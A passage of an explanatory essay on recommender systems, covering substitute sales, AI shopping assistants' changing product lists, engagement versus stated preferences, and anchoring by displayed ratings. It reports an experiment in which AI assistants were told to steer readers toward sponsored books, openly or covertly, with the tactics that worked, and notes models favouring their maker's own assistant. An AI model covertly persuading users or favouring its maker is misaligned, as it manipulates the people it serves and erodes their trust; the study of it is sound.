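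A shop can also easily overestimate what its recommender earns. The cheaper machine brings in €0.45 per visitor, but €0.24 of that replaces sales of the original, so the gain is €0.21. Wan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kumar and Hosanagar that measured this effect for substitutes. A link from one product's page to another raised the second product's sales by 24.5 per cent. The first product got 7 per cent more page views but 8.5 per cent fewer sales per view, so its total sales fell by about 2 per cent.

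In the University of Florida's *How helpful are product recommendations, really?* (2018), Kumar gives another reason to distrust large estimates. Shoppers can often find the recommended product anyway through the site's search box and category pages.

### Shopping with and without alternatives

Wan and colleagues tested this at the clothing and homeware retailer. For nine weeks from April 2015, half of the visitors saw the four recommendations on each product page and the other half saw the same pages without them. The analysis covers 430,349 visitors and 573,665 shopping searches. Each search includes everything a visitor did in one subcategory until they bought something or the data ended. The journal version appeared in 2024, but the experiment is now more than ten years old.

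Visitors who saw the recommendations bought something in 6.1 per cent of searches, compared with 6.0 per cent for those who didn't. They opened an average of 0.36 recommended products per search. The other group opened an average of 0.21 products per search that the system would have recommended. This supports Kumar's point, since visitors would apparently have found more than half of the recommended products they opened by themselves.

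Buyers who had seen recommendations paid about $0.40 less. The difference was larger in categories where prices were higher or varied more, as one would expect if people used the links to find cheaper options. But part of the difference may come from a change in who bought. If the recommendations persuaded some extra people to buy inexpensive items, the average price would fall without saving the other buyers any money.

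The researchers also conclude that visitors found products that suited them better, but the evidence for this is weaker. They had no direct measure of fit, so they used the recommender's own score for how similar a product was to the first item the visitor opened. They treated that score as a sign of the product's value to the visitor, then removed the part due to price or to qualities everyone would appreciate, and used the remainder to measure fit. This measure was higher for visitors who saw the recommendations, but the system had chosen those recommendations for their high scores.

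Wan and colleagues recalculated the scores using only visitors who saw no recommendations, and got similar results. This rules out the recommendations having inflated the scores. The similar results don't show that products viewed together are good for the people who view them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan raise the same difficulty about inferring preferences from behaviour.

An earlier version of the study, *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (2020), estimates how the retailer and its shoppers divided the benefit. The total was $56,631, or 3.8 per cent of sales, with two-thirds going to the retailer as extra revenue and one-third to shoppers as lower prices. The two shares are hard to compare because the retailer's is revenue before costs, and the shoppers' leaves out any benefit from a better fit or a quicker search. The retailer didn't favour high-margin products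 or try to clear stock, so the results may not apply to one that does either.

The recommendations partly replaced other ways of searching. Each extra recommended page a visitor opened took the place of about 0.65 category pages and 0.12 pages of search results. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, an experiment with 555,800 customers of a large online marketplace, likewise found that customers searched more when the researchers made the suggestions on the home page less relevant. Customers who saw fewer products from a category they were interested in made up for it with more specific searches. Those who saw more products from a category searched it more often in general terms, which suggests that recommendations can also create new interest.

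### Alternatives at a different price

Shops may have a commercial reason not to recommend items at a range of prices, even if this would help people find lower prices. In a field experiment at a US fashion retailer, Kumar, Wan and Li (2019), in *Is It Beneficial to Recommend Differently Priced Products?*, found that shoppers were less likely to buy a recommended product if its price differed from that of the reference item. A newer version by Wan puts the reduction at 21 per cent and finds a stronger effect for closely related products.

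The 2019 version also estimates, from a simulation, that total sales would rise by 5 per cent if the shop replaced its differently priced recommendations with similarly priced ones. The newer version uses a different statistical method, which reduces the estimate to 4 per cent. Both figures depend on how well the model predicts purchases from a page that the shop never showed.

The experiment randomised whether visitors saw recommendations, but not the price differences, which depended on the products the algorithm chose. A much cheaper shirt may also differ from the reference shirt in cloth or style. Wan therefore varied the prices at random in a separate online experiment, which supported the field result.

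Filling the page with similarly priced products could leave shoppers worse off even if sales rose. Some would see products closer to the price they had in mind, but others would lose a quick way to find something cheaper. Sales figures alone can't show which group is larger.

### Which products gain

*When do Recommender Systems Work the Best?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2016) examines which kinds of products benefit from recommendations. For two weeks in August 2013, one of North America's largest retailers showed half of 184,375 new visitors a panel headed "People who purchased this item also purchased". The panel raised the conversion rate, the share of product views that ended in a purchase, by 5.9 per cent.

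Online workers classified more than 37,000 products as mainly practical, such as computer memory, or mainly for pleasure, such as stuffed toys. Practical products sold better to begin with, but recommendations increased sales more for products bought for pleasure. The increase was also larger for cheaper products and for those with many reviews or long descriptions. It was smaller for products with high average ratings, perhaps because a good rating and a recommendation both reassure the buyer.

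The later journal version, *How Do Product Attributes and Reviews Moderate the Impact of Recommender Systems*, reports an overall rise in conversion of 7.5 per cent. Recommendations increased views most for practical products, but they increased purchases per view most for products bought for pleasure. A shop might therefore use recommendations to make practical products easier to find and to help people decide about products bought for pleasure.

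These results are less informative about alternatives than the clothing retailer's results. A panel based on purchases tends to include accessories, and a shopper who buys a case because it appeared beside a camera hasn't found an alternative to the camera. The researchers measured sales and views, so the results also don't show whether buyers were happy with what they bought.

### What AI assistants offer

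Someone who asks an AI assistant what to buy may never visit a page that lists alternatives. In marketing research, the "consideration set" is the few brands that a buyer seriously considers. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) introduces the term "generated set" for the short list that an assistant produces in its place. If the shopper has no reference item in mind, the first product in the answer can become one.

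Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, audited such lists in September 2026. They took 117 product questions from published collections of real chatbot conversations and asked each one three times on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google Search, where an AI Overview may appear above the results. They also sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through the programming interfaces (APIs) that software developers use. The team used internet addresses in the Netherlands, did not log in, and started a new conversation for each chatbot request. The three consumer services gave 836 answers, of which 700 recommended at least one product or brand.

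| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best, overall or in a category | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Grouped products by category | 71% | 65% | 44% |
| Average overlap between repeated answers | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |

ChatGPT narrowed the choice the most, usually by naming its own pick. Most of its answers also grouped products by category, which leaves shoppers some room to choose based on their needs.

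The last row compares the products in two answers to the same question by dividing the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five with two products in common would score 2 / 8 = 0.25, and ChatGPT's repeated answers scored lower. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the audit counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, ChatGPT's answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from AI Overviews. One shopper may therefore get a confident recommendation for a single product, and another who asks the same question a few hours later may get one for a different product. A person who asks once sees only a small part of the wide range of products that appear across many answers.

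The audit covered only broad questions about physical products, and AI Overviews appeared in just 134 of 351 searches. It also did not assess whether the recommended products were good value or suited the person asking, so a list that changes could reflect careless selection or many equally good options.

Other research has found more agreement between models. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compares the brands that models name in 42 categories with the ones they pick. In 26 categories, the models as a group named one brand, usually a market leader such as Walmart, but picked another, often one with a more specialist following. Anthropic's models also recommended Claude, the company's own assistant, in 92 per cent of their answers to a question about AI assistants, compared with 15 per cent for other companies' models. Models can agree on brands and still produce the changing lists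 found in the audit, because a brand may sell dozens of products and a list can include several brands.

Some assistants can also make the purchase, and the shopper may then see no alternatives. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) gave AI agents eight products to choose from, in random positions on the page, and different models produced very different market shares. According to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), agents can also concentrate their purchases on a few products, and a model update can shift market shares substantially. A shopper who delegates the choice could therefore get a different product after an update, even if their needs and the products stayed the same.

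## Ranking for experiences the user is glad of afterwards

When the film shop ranked its six films by the rating viewers were expected to give after watching, film C came first. The shop had these forecasts in its table, but a real shop would struggle to get them. It can record a click within seconds, but viewers don't know whether a film was worth their time until it ends, and few then tell the shop. Those who do had chosen to watch the film, so their ratings are a poor guide to what everyone else would think of it.

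Lerman (2026) adds in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that impulsive reactions are faster and more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A model trained on behaviour will therefore mostly learn impulses, and its accuracy may look excellent.

### Surveys, buttons and return visits

A service can find out whether users are glad of an experience by asking them afterwards. Asking about everything would annoy them, so the service asks about a few items and uses a model to predict the other answers. Facebook does this for Reels, its short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asks "How well does this video match your interests?" to a random sample of viewers, who answer on a five-point scale. Meta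 trains a model to predict the answers and uses the predictions in ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction, but lists sparse data and bias among the difficulties.

Social Media Today reports Meta's figures for how well its recommendations matched users' true interests: 48.3 per cent before the surveys and more than 70 per cent after. "True interests" probably means the survey answers, in which case the system got better at matching those answers, and the benefit to viewers depends on what they were asked. Here they were asked about their interests, so someone could truthfully give top marks to a clip of celebrity gossip and still regret an evening spent on such clips.

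People can also volunteer an opinion, for instance by pressing Facebook's "Show More" or "Show Less" button. These presses are much scarcer than likes and other interactions, which Meta says supply billions of training examples. But Meta also notes that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) points to earlier work that uses a "show me less" button as an anchor. The system measures how closely each common signal, such as a click or a long pause, is associated with the rare but clear one, and weights the common signals accordingly.

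Another approach, which they credit to Agarwal and colleagues, treats the probability that a user will return as a sign of lasting satisfaction. People can get absorbed in a feed without deciding to, but opening it again the next day usually takes a decision. Data on return visits is also available for every user. But a return may follow hundreds of posts, and it is hard to know which of them led to it. People also come back out of habit, and a job seeker who found a good job through France Travail would have good reason not to return.

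### Why longer sessions can be worse

A provider that cares only about its users can still harm them if it infers what they want from their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* by modelling each user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead, and what is good for the user is defined in the model by System 2's preferences.

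A user scrolls through posts one at a time. After each post there is a probability *q* that system 2 still wants more. While it does, a post is worth *v* on average, but reading it uses time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. Once system 2 has had enough, the user ought to leave. With probability *p*, however, the latest post hooks system 1 and the user goes on to another, which adds nothing and costs *W*. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. On average:

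posts viewed = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the posts the user wanted and the second covers the extra ones. With *W* set to 1 and some invented values for the rest, five feeds compare as follows:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | *v* | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
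| Interesting for longer | 0.833 | 0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.800 | 0.500 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| More moreish, with better posts | 0.800 | 0.500 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.800 | 0.714 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Three of the new feeds raise the session from five posts to six. A trial that measured only session length would show them as equal improvements, though one of them cuts the user's original benefit by 40 per cent. Moreishness isn't always bad, since posts that are hard to put down may also be better.

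If the provider made the last feed any more moreish, the user's net benefit would fall below zero, and a user who foresaw this would stop visiting. As the provider increased moreishness, it would therefore see sessions grow steadily longer and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the provider varies only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

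In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the site, which is a reason to trust return visits more than session length. But the user returns whenever the expected benefit is above zero, so return visits would not distinguish a feed worth 1.5 from one worth 3.5. The model also assumes that people forecast their benefit correctly. Someone who wrongly believes each night that they will stop after five posts may keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off.

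### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar and colleagues ask which item a person picks, where the two-system model asks when they stop. They give each item two values for each user. Enrichment is what the person gets out of it, and temptation is its pull at the moment of choice. The person picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = *w* × enrichment + (1 − *w*) × temptation

The options include things outside the service, such as opening another app or going to bed. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix's old DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

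Suppose that *w* is 0.25, so temptation dominates the choice. Ratings follow the same formula, but people reflect more when they rate something, so enrichment has a weight of 0.75 there. The values are invented:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long epic | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| Good documentary | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Reality show | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
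| Scrolling on a phone | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | – |

A service that ranks by ratings will suggest the epic, but the user will ignore it, pick up the phone and gain 1. A service that ranks by clicks will suggest the reality show, and the user will gain 2. The documentary is the best suggestion, because the user will watch it and gain 6. If the service also suggests the reality show, the user will watch that instead and gain only 2, so an extra suggestion can do harm even though the user is free to ignore it.

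In general, the service should recommend the item with the highest value of:

chance of being chosen × its enrichment + chance of being passed over × average enrichment of the outside option

Anwar and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal when the provider knows everything except which outside option the user has at that moment. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the rule may favour recommending something dull or nothing at all, which few providers would want to do.

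The rule outperformed four others, including ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings, in simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items. When the alternatives outside the service were tempting but poor, ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by ratings because it kept them away from something worse. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the simulations could hardly have shown it to be wrong. A second test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the choices and assume that temptation had no influence on the ratings. They also limit the model to services where people choose what to watch, because in a social feed, seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

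### The cost of retraining a feed

Users who dislike what they are shown can try to train the algorithm by refusing its recommendations. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In one of his examples, someone wants calm music at work but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The algorithm plays those songs by default because they keep people listening for longer and enough other listeners really prefer them.

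Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to the listener and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. Refusing the singer costs 8 now and gains 2 each time the algorithm plays something calm instead. Shirali shows that refusing pays only if the listener looks ahead over more interactions than this:

critical horizon = value of calm / (value of calm − value of singer) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

A less patient listener will accept the singer, and the algorithm will keep recommending the singer's songs. If those songs were worth 9, the horizon would be 10. Feeds that are only slightly wrong are therefore the hardest for users to correct, although users also lose the least by tolerating them.

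A button for expressing disinterest shortens the horizon, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. The listener can make the point with the button and still enjoy the singer some of the time. If *k* is the time a calm song holds the listener divided by the time the singer does, and *c* is the cost of pressing the button, the horizon becomes:

[value of calm − (*k* × value of singer − *c*)] / (value of calm − value of singer)

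With *k* at 0.5 and *c* at 1, this is [10 − (4 − 1)] / 2 = 3.5 interactions instead of 5. The result is purely theoretical. It assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly interprets everyone's behaviour. A button on a real service helps only if the provider uses the presses to rank content.

### Posts that Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose with what people said they valued. The study ran for two weeks in February 2023, and its final version appeared in 2025. The 806 participants lived in the United States and used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected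 the ten latest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then judged the posts from both feeds in a single random order.

The table shows the effect of engagement-based ranking compared with the chronological feed. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers varied for posts in the chronological feed.

| Judgement | Effect |
|---|---|
| The author expresses anger | +0.47 |
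| The post is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| The post makes the reader angry | +0.27 |
| The post makes the reader happy | +0.12 |
| The reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| The reader wants to see posts like this (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own trials had found that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site than the chronological one. But users said they valued its selection of posts only slightly more, and its political posts less. The slight preference overall suggests that the ranking did a fair job outside politics.

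Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from each person's roughly 20 posts. They scored a post 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement-based one. But the reduction came almost entirely from removing posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore show them more of what they already agree with.

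This differs from the Facebook audit that Kleinberg and Mullainathan relied on, where people's stated preferences were more even-handed than the ranking. That audit dealt with race and religion, and many people may be ashamed to favour their own race but content to favour their own party. The small pool of posts may also have contributed. The algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement, and civil posts from opponents may have been rare. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer increased people's exposure to their own side.

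The audit covered only Twitter, at one moment before it became X in July 2023 and later changed its ranking. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-week experiment on X in 2023 and also found that the algorithmic feed increased engagement. The feed also made users' political opinions more conservative, an effect that asking people about single posts could not detect.

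### Changing what people see for several weeks

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid hostile posts to see what people would do without them. 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension. Software estimated what share of people would call each text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. For six weeks, the extension hid every text that scored above 0.3, about 7 per cent of posts, comments and replies, from a randomly selected group of these users.

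An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 9 per cent, or 1.3 minutes a day, and the number of advertisements on people's Facebook pages fell by 27 per cent. The same users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media. A provider that equated engagement with satisfaction would conclude that hiding insults had made the service worse. The closing survey found no significant change in well-being, but only about half of the users answered it, so it could easily have missed one.

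They looked at the question more closely in a survey experiment with 4,120 people, who copied out two posts as practice for a longer paid task. The second post was either toxic or a milder version of the same sentence. In one pair, the toxic post expressed hatred of Black people and the mild one hatred of Mondays. Another pair contrasted a crude insult with a polite one. Participants could click to read the comments, for no extra pay. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for copying out 100 more posts.

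The toxic versions raised the share of people who opened the comments by 6.1 percentage points, or 18 per cent of the average. The racist post had the stronger effect, at 9.4 points. People also wanted about $0.62 more to put up with it, on an average of roughly $13. The crude insult didn't change how much money people wanted, and they found it more entertaining than the polite version.

So the post that attracted the most extra clicks seems to have been the one that people least wanted more of. But the evidence of harm is much weaker than the evidence of extra clicks. The payment result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a pilot group, or when they kept only the people who had understood all the instructions. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, and its abstract now reports the effect on curiosity but doesn't mention welfare.

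A team led by William Brady went further and built whole feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which *Nature* published in 2026. The experiment ran on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own ranking, during the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

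The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content, compared with the chronological feed, by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3 per cent, so the figure of nearly 80 per cent may mainly reflect outrage. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did.

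The participants had used their feeds for weeks before answering, so their answers are better evidence of satisfaction than ratings of single posts. It's less clear what they liked about the feeds. Kellogg Insight attributes the calmer feed to users hearing less from extremists and says the team made no decisions about content, but according to the university's account, the algorithm also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Bluesky's users lean left, and many may have welcomed a break from politics that November.

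The engagement-based feed did not significantly increase how much people posted, liked or shared. This fits the toxicity experiment, where hiding hostile posts reduced time on Facebook and clicks into comments but had no consistent effect on likes and posts across the three sites. Hostility seems to increase browsing more than it increases posting or liking.

### When to believe what people say

Most of this evidence gives people's answers priority over their behaviour, which is open to question. The researcher who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* had stated a preference for it. People often ask for films, news and music that suit the person they would like to be. They can also answer carelessly. Participants in the Twitter audit answered the same questions about each of roughly 20 posts, and Milli and colleagues could not rule out fatigue, although they excluded people who failed attention checks.

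In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce the temptation to give respectable answers by asking 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to put together a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-based feed contained and found the result more satisfying. They also cared about diversity, so feeds based on considered choices might not be one-sided. But the researchers had selected people whose behaviour differed from their stated preferences, and people may find it easier to choose balanced news for somebody else than for themselves.

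The way a provider asks users what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people compared their usual kind of feed with one based on what they had said they wanted. After an interview, 48 per cent preferred the new feed and 29 per cent preferred their usual kind. After a structured form, the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, a difference too small to count as a preference. People may know what they want but be unable to express it on a form.

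People's answers are most trustworthy when they concern something specific they have just finished, such as a film they rate at the end. A watchlist shows only what someone hopes to watch. Ratings work less well for a single post among hundreds, because people barely remember it. For such posts, a short survey of a random sample is safer than waiting for volunteers. Pressing "Show Less" takes a little effort, so each press is probably sincere, but people who never press it may be unhappy too.

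Clicks and viewing time are good enough for ranking where people seldom regret what they choose, as with the milk in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's smart pantry. They are least reliable in endless feeds and for items that provoke anger or curiosity. Return visits are better for judging a whole service over several months than for ranking its items, and they are weak evidence about people who have nowhere else to go because all their friends are there.

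## Ranking to change what users do

The rankings described so far are based on estimates of what a user wants, either now or in hindsight. A provider can also rank items to encourage something it would like users to do. Jannach and Adomavicius's list of provider purposes includes guiding people to other product categories and away from best-sellers. A shop may want customers to buy a more expensive version of a product, and a video service may want viewers to stop watching and go to bed.

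The film shop wanted customers to rent from a neglected genre. It could put film E at the top of everyone's list, but many customers would ignore it. A more flexible method adds a fixed bonus to the score of every film in the genre:

score = taste match + bonus

Film E has a taste match of 3.6. A bonus of 0.6 raises its score to 4.2, second to film A at 4.6 and just ahead of film C at 4.1. A bonus of 1.1 raises it to 4.7 and puts it first. The bonus is how many rating points of taste match the shop is willing to give up to have the genre seen. For someone who dislikes the genre and has a taste match of 2.0 for film E, the film still won't rank near the top, so the shop promotes it mainly to people who might accept it.

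A bonus changes only an item's position in the list. The provider can also change what it displays beside the item, such as a predicted rating or a description. An AI assistant can go further and argue for the item in conversation.

### Places and neighbours

*Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants spent real money on songs after having plenty of time to explore them. A song's place on the screen influenced what they bought, but star ratings, download counts and recommendations did not.

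People can also become more likely to choose an item because of the other options shown with it. Teppan and Felfernig tested this with an imaginary investment of €5,000, in a paper in *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011). One group chose between public bonds, gold and mixed funds. Another group had the same options plus shares, which offered a higher return at a much higher risk. More people in the second group chose mixed funds, which now looked like a compromise between gold and shares. Bonds became the most popular choice when a savings book was added as the safest option, but the increase in bonds' share of choices was not statistically significant.

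A shop could therefore promote a product by adding a more extreme one next to it, without moving the product or changing its description. A formula that scores every item separately would miss this effect.

These ways of steering shoppers have limits. Kumar, Wan and Li found that shoppers at a fashion retailer were reluctant to buy differently priced recommendations, which makes it harder to move them to a more expensive version.

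### False ratings

Many services show a predicted rating beside each item. When people have to give a number, they tend to stay close to one they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang looked for it in three laboratory experiments. The same workshop volume contains them, and a journal later published them as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

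In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. The researchers showed most of them a made-up rating and told them a recommender had predicted they would give it. People who saw a prediction of 1.5 before the episode rated it 2.78 on average, those who saw 4.5 rated it 3.48, and those who saw no prediction rated it 3.22.

The gap was nearly as large when people saw the prediction only after the episode, with averages of 2.88 and 3.43. In those groups, the prediction can't have affected how much people enjoyed watching, so it must have influenced them when they chose a rating.

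When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the averages were 2.83 and 3.08, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People apparently treated the prediction as evidence about the episode and gave it less weight when they had less reason to trust it.

The second experiment, with 197 people, used a working recommender and moved its real predictions up or down by 1.5 points. Ratings ended up 0.40 points above the real prediction after an upward shift and 0.12 below it after a downward one. In the third, 61 people rated jokes with shifts of several sizes. Raising the prediction by 1.5 points led to ratings 0.53 above the real prediction, and lowering it by 1.5 led to ratings 0.53 below. Across the whole range:

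change in rating per point of distortion = (0.53 + 0.53) / (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.35

The correlation between the distortion and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people's ratings moved slightly in the opposite direction.

The same team then asked people to name a price for digital songs. According to the Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), each extra star displayed raised the price people would pay by 10 to 15 per cent. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* reports that randomly assigned ratings influenced what participants would pay even when they had to listen to a sample first.

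This seems to contradict Antenore and colleagues, who found no effect of star ratings on song purchases. The results may differ because people were given different tasks. Someone who has heard two songs probably knows which one they prefer, but may not know whether it is worth 80 cents or a dollar, and can use the stars as a hint. If so, false ratings change the numbers people give more than they change people's tastes. The experiments differed in other ways, though, and none of them compared the two tasks directly.

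Distorted ratings also make a recommender look better than it is. If a system predicts 4.5 for the comedy but hides the prediction, the average rating is 3.22, which is 1.28 points below the prediction. If it shows the prediction, the average rises to 3.48 and the gap shrinks to 1.02. The system appears a fifth more accurate without having learned anything about its users. It then uses the distorted ratings to make new predictions. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that this lowers the quality of later recommendations and proposes an algorithm that corrects ratings for the known bias. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, examine different ways of displaying the prediction. A service could also hide the prediction until the user has given a rating.

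### An assistant that argues for a product

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared placement and argument directly. In January and February 2026, 2,012 American ebook readers each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored without telling the readers. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and people choosing freely would have picked one about 20 per cent of the time.

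One group used an ordinary search page that listed two sponsored books above eight others. The other four groups talked to an AI assistant, which ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches, one of them sponsored.

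In the first chat group, the assistant put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the second, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The third group faced the same persuasion but received a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels. In the fourth, they told the assistant to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing (points) |
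|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

Placement had very little effect. The result for the search page was not reliably above chance, and moving from search to chat added 4.4 percentage points, which could also be due to chance. Adding argument to the chat with placement raised the result by 34.4 points with the same layout. The five models were about equally persuasive. Placement may matter more on a real shopping site, because people choosing a free book have a reason to look around.

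To persuade people, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, praised it in superlatives, and connected it to what the person had told them. They rarely made outright false claims. But the tactics most closely associated with people choosing the sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation, and some people may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

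The detection score combines two things. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and everyone else scored the share of the products they named that really were sponsored. In the openly persuasive chat, 22.3 per cent of people noticed a bias, and 80.1 per cent of the products they named were sponsored:

detection score = 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179

Most people failed to detect the persuasion because they never suspected any. When the model hid its intent, only 14.6 per cent noticed a bias. Hidden persuasion was less effective for the sponsor, however. Open persuasion raised sponsored choices 41 percentage points above the 20 per cent expected by chance, while hidden persuasion raised them 21 points. When hiding their intent, the models toned down their personal appeals and wrote fuller descriptions of the rival books.

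The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. From the published standard errors, the true reduction could be anything from nothing to about 12 points, and the two groups took part a few weeks apart, so the result doesn't prove that labels are useless. Even a 12-point reduction would have left sponsored choices far above chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people read the label as a fact about the book and didn't apply it to the assistant's advice. The models' arguments were also much the same with or without the labels.

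### Did people want the books they chose?

After choosing, participants could keep their book or exchange it for one dollar. In each group, between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent kept it, and the groups didn't differ reliably. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real conviction, because people talked into a book they didn't want would have taken the dollar. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, but most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

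The participants placed little value on the books. In every group, more than 60 per cent preferred a dollar to an ebook from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, and in a pilot with a two-dollar bonus, nearly everyone took the money. The experiment covered only ebooks, and it is probably easier to steer people's choice of something they care so little about than their choice of a laptop or a pension.

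The exchange also can't show whether steering made people worse off. Suppose a reader would have chosen a book worth $4 to them, but the assistant talks them into one worth $2. They would refuse the dollar in both cases, even though steering left them with a book worth $2 less to them. A flattering description may also make a book seem more valuable for a few minutes without making it better to read. People in the chat groups enjoyed shopping more than people who used the search page, but they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. The obvious test would be to ask them again after they had read the book.

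The steering may still have been fairly harmless in this experiment. The catalogue came from two lists of the decade's best books on Goodreads, a site for readers, and the assistant offered the five closest matches to each request. Several were probably about equally good, so it mattered little which one the reader chose. This wouldn't hold for a sponsor whose product was worse or more expensive than the alternatives.

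About a third of people had kept their book, and the debriefing lowered that share by five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Sponsorship alone can't explain the drop, since the group with labels already knew about the sponsorship and changed their minds just as often. People may have objected to learning that the assistant had been trying to manipulate them, or the debriefing itself may have prompted second thoughts. Users of the search page hardly changed their minds, so an assistant that favours sponsors may risk losing more trust than a search page does.

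### Asking for a comparison table

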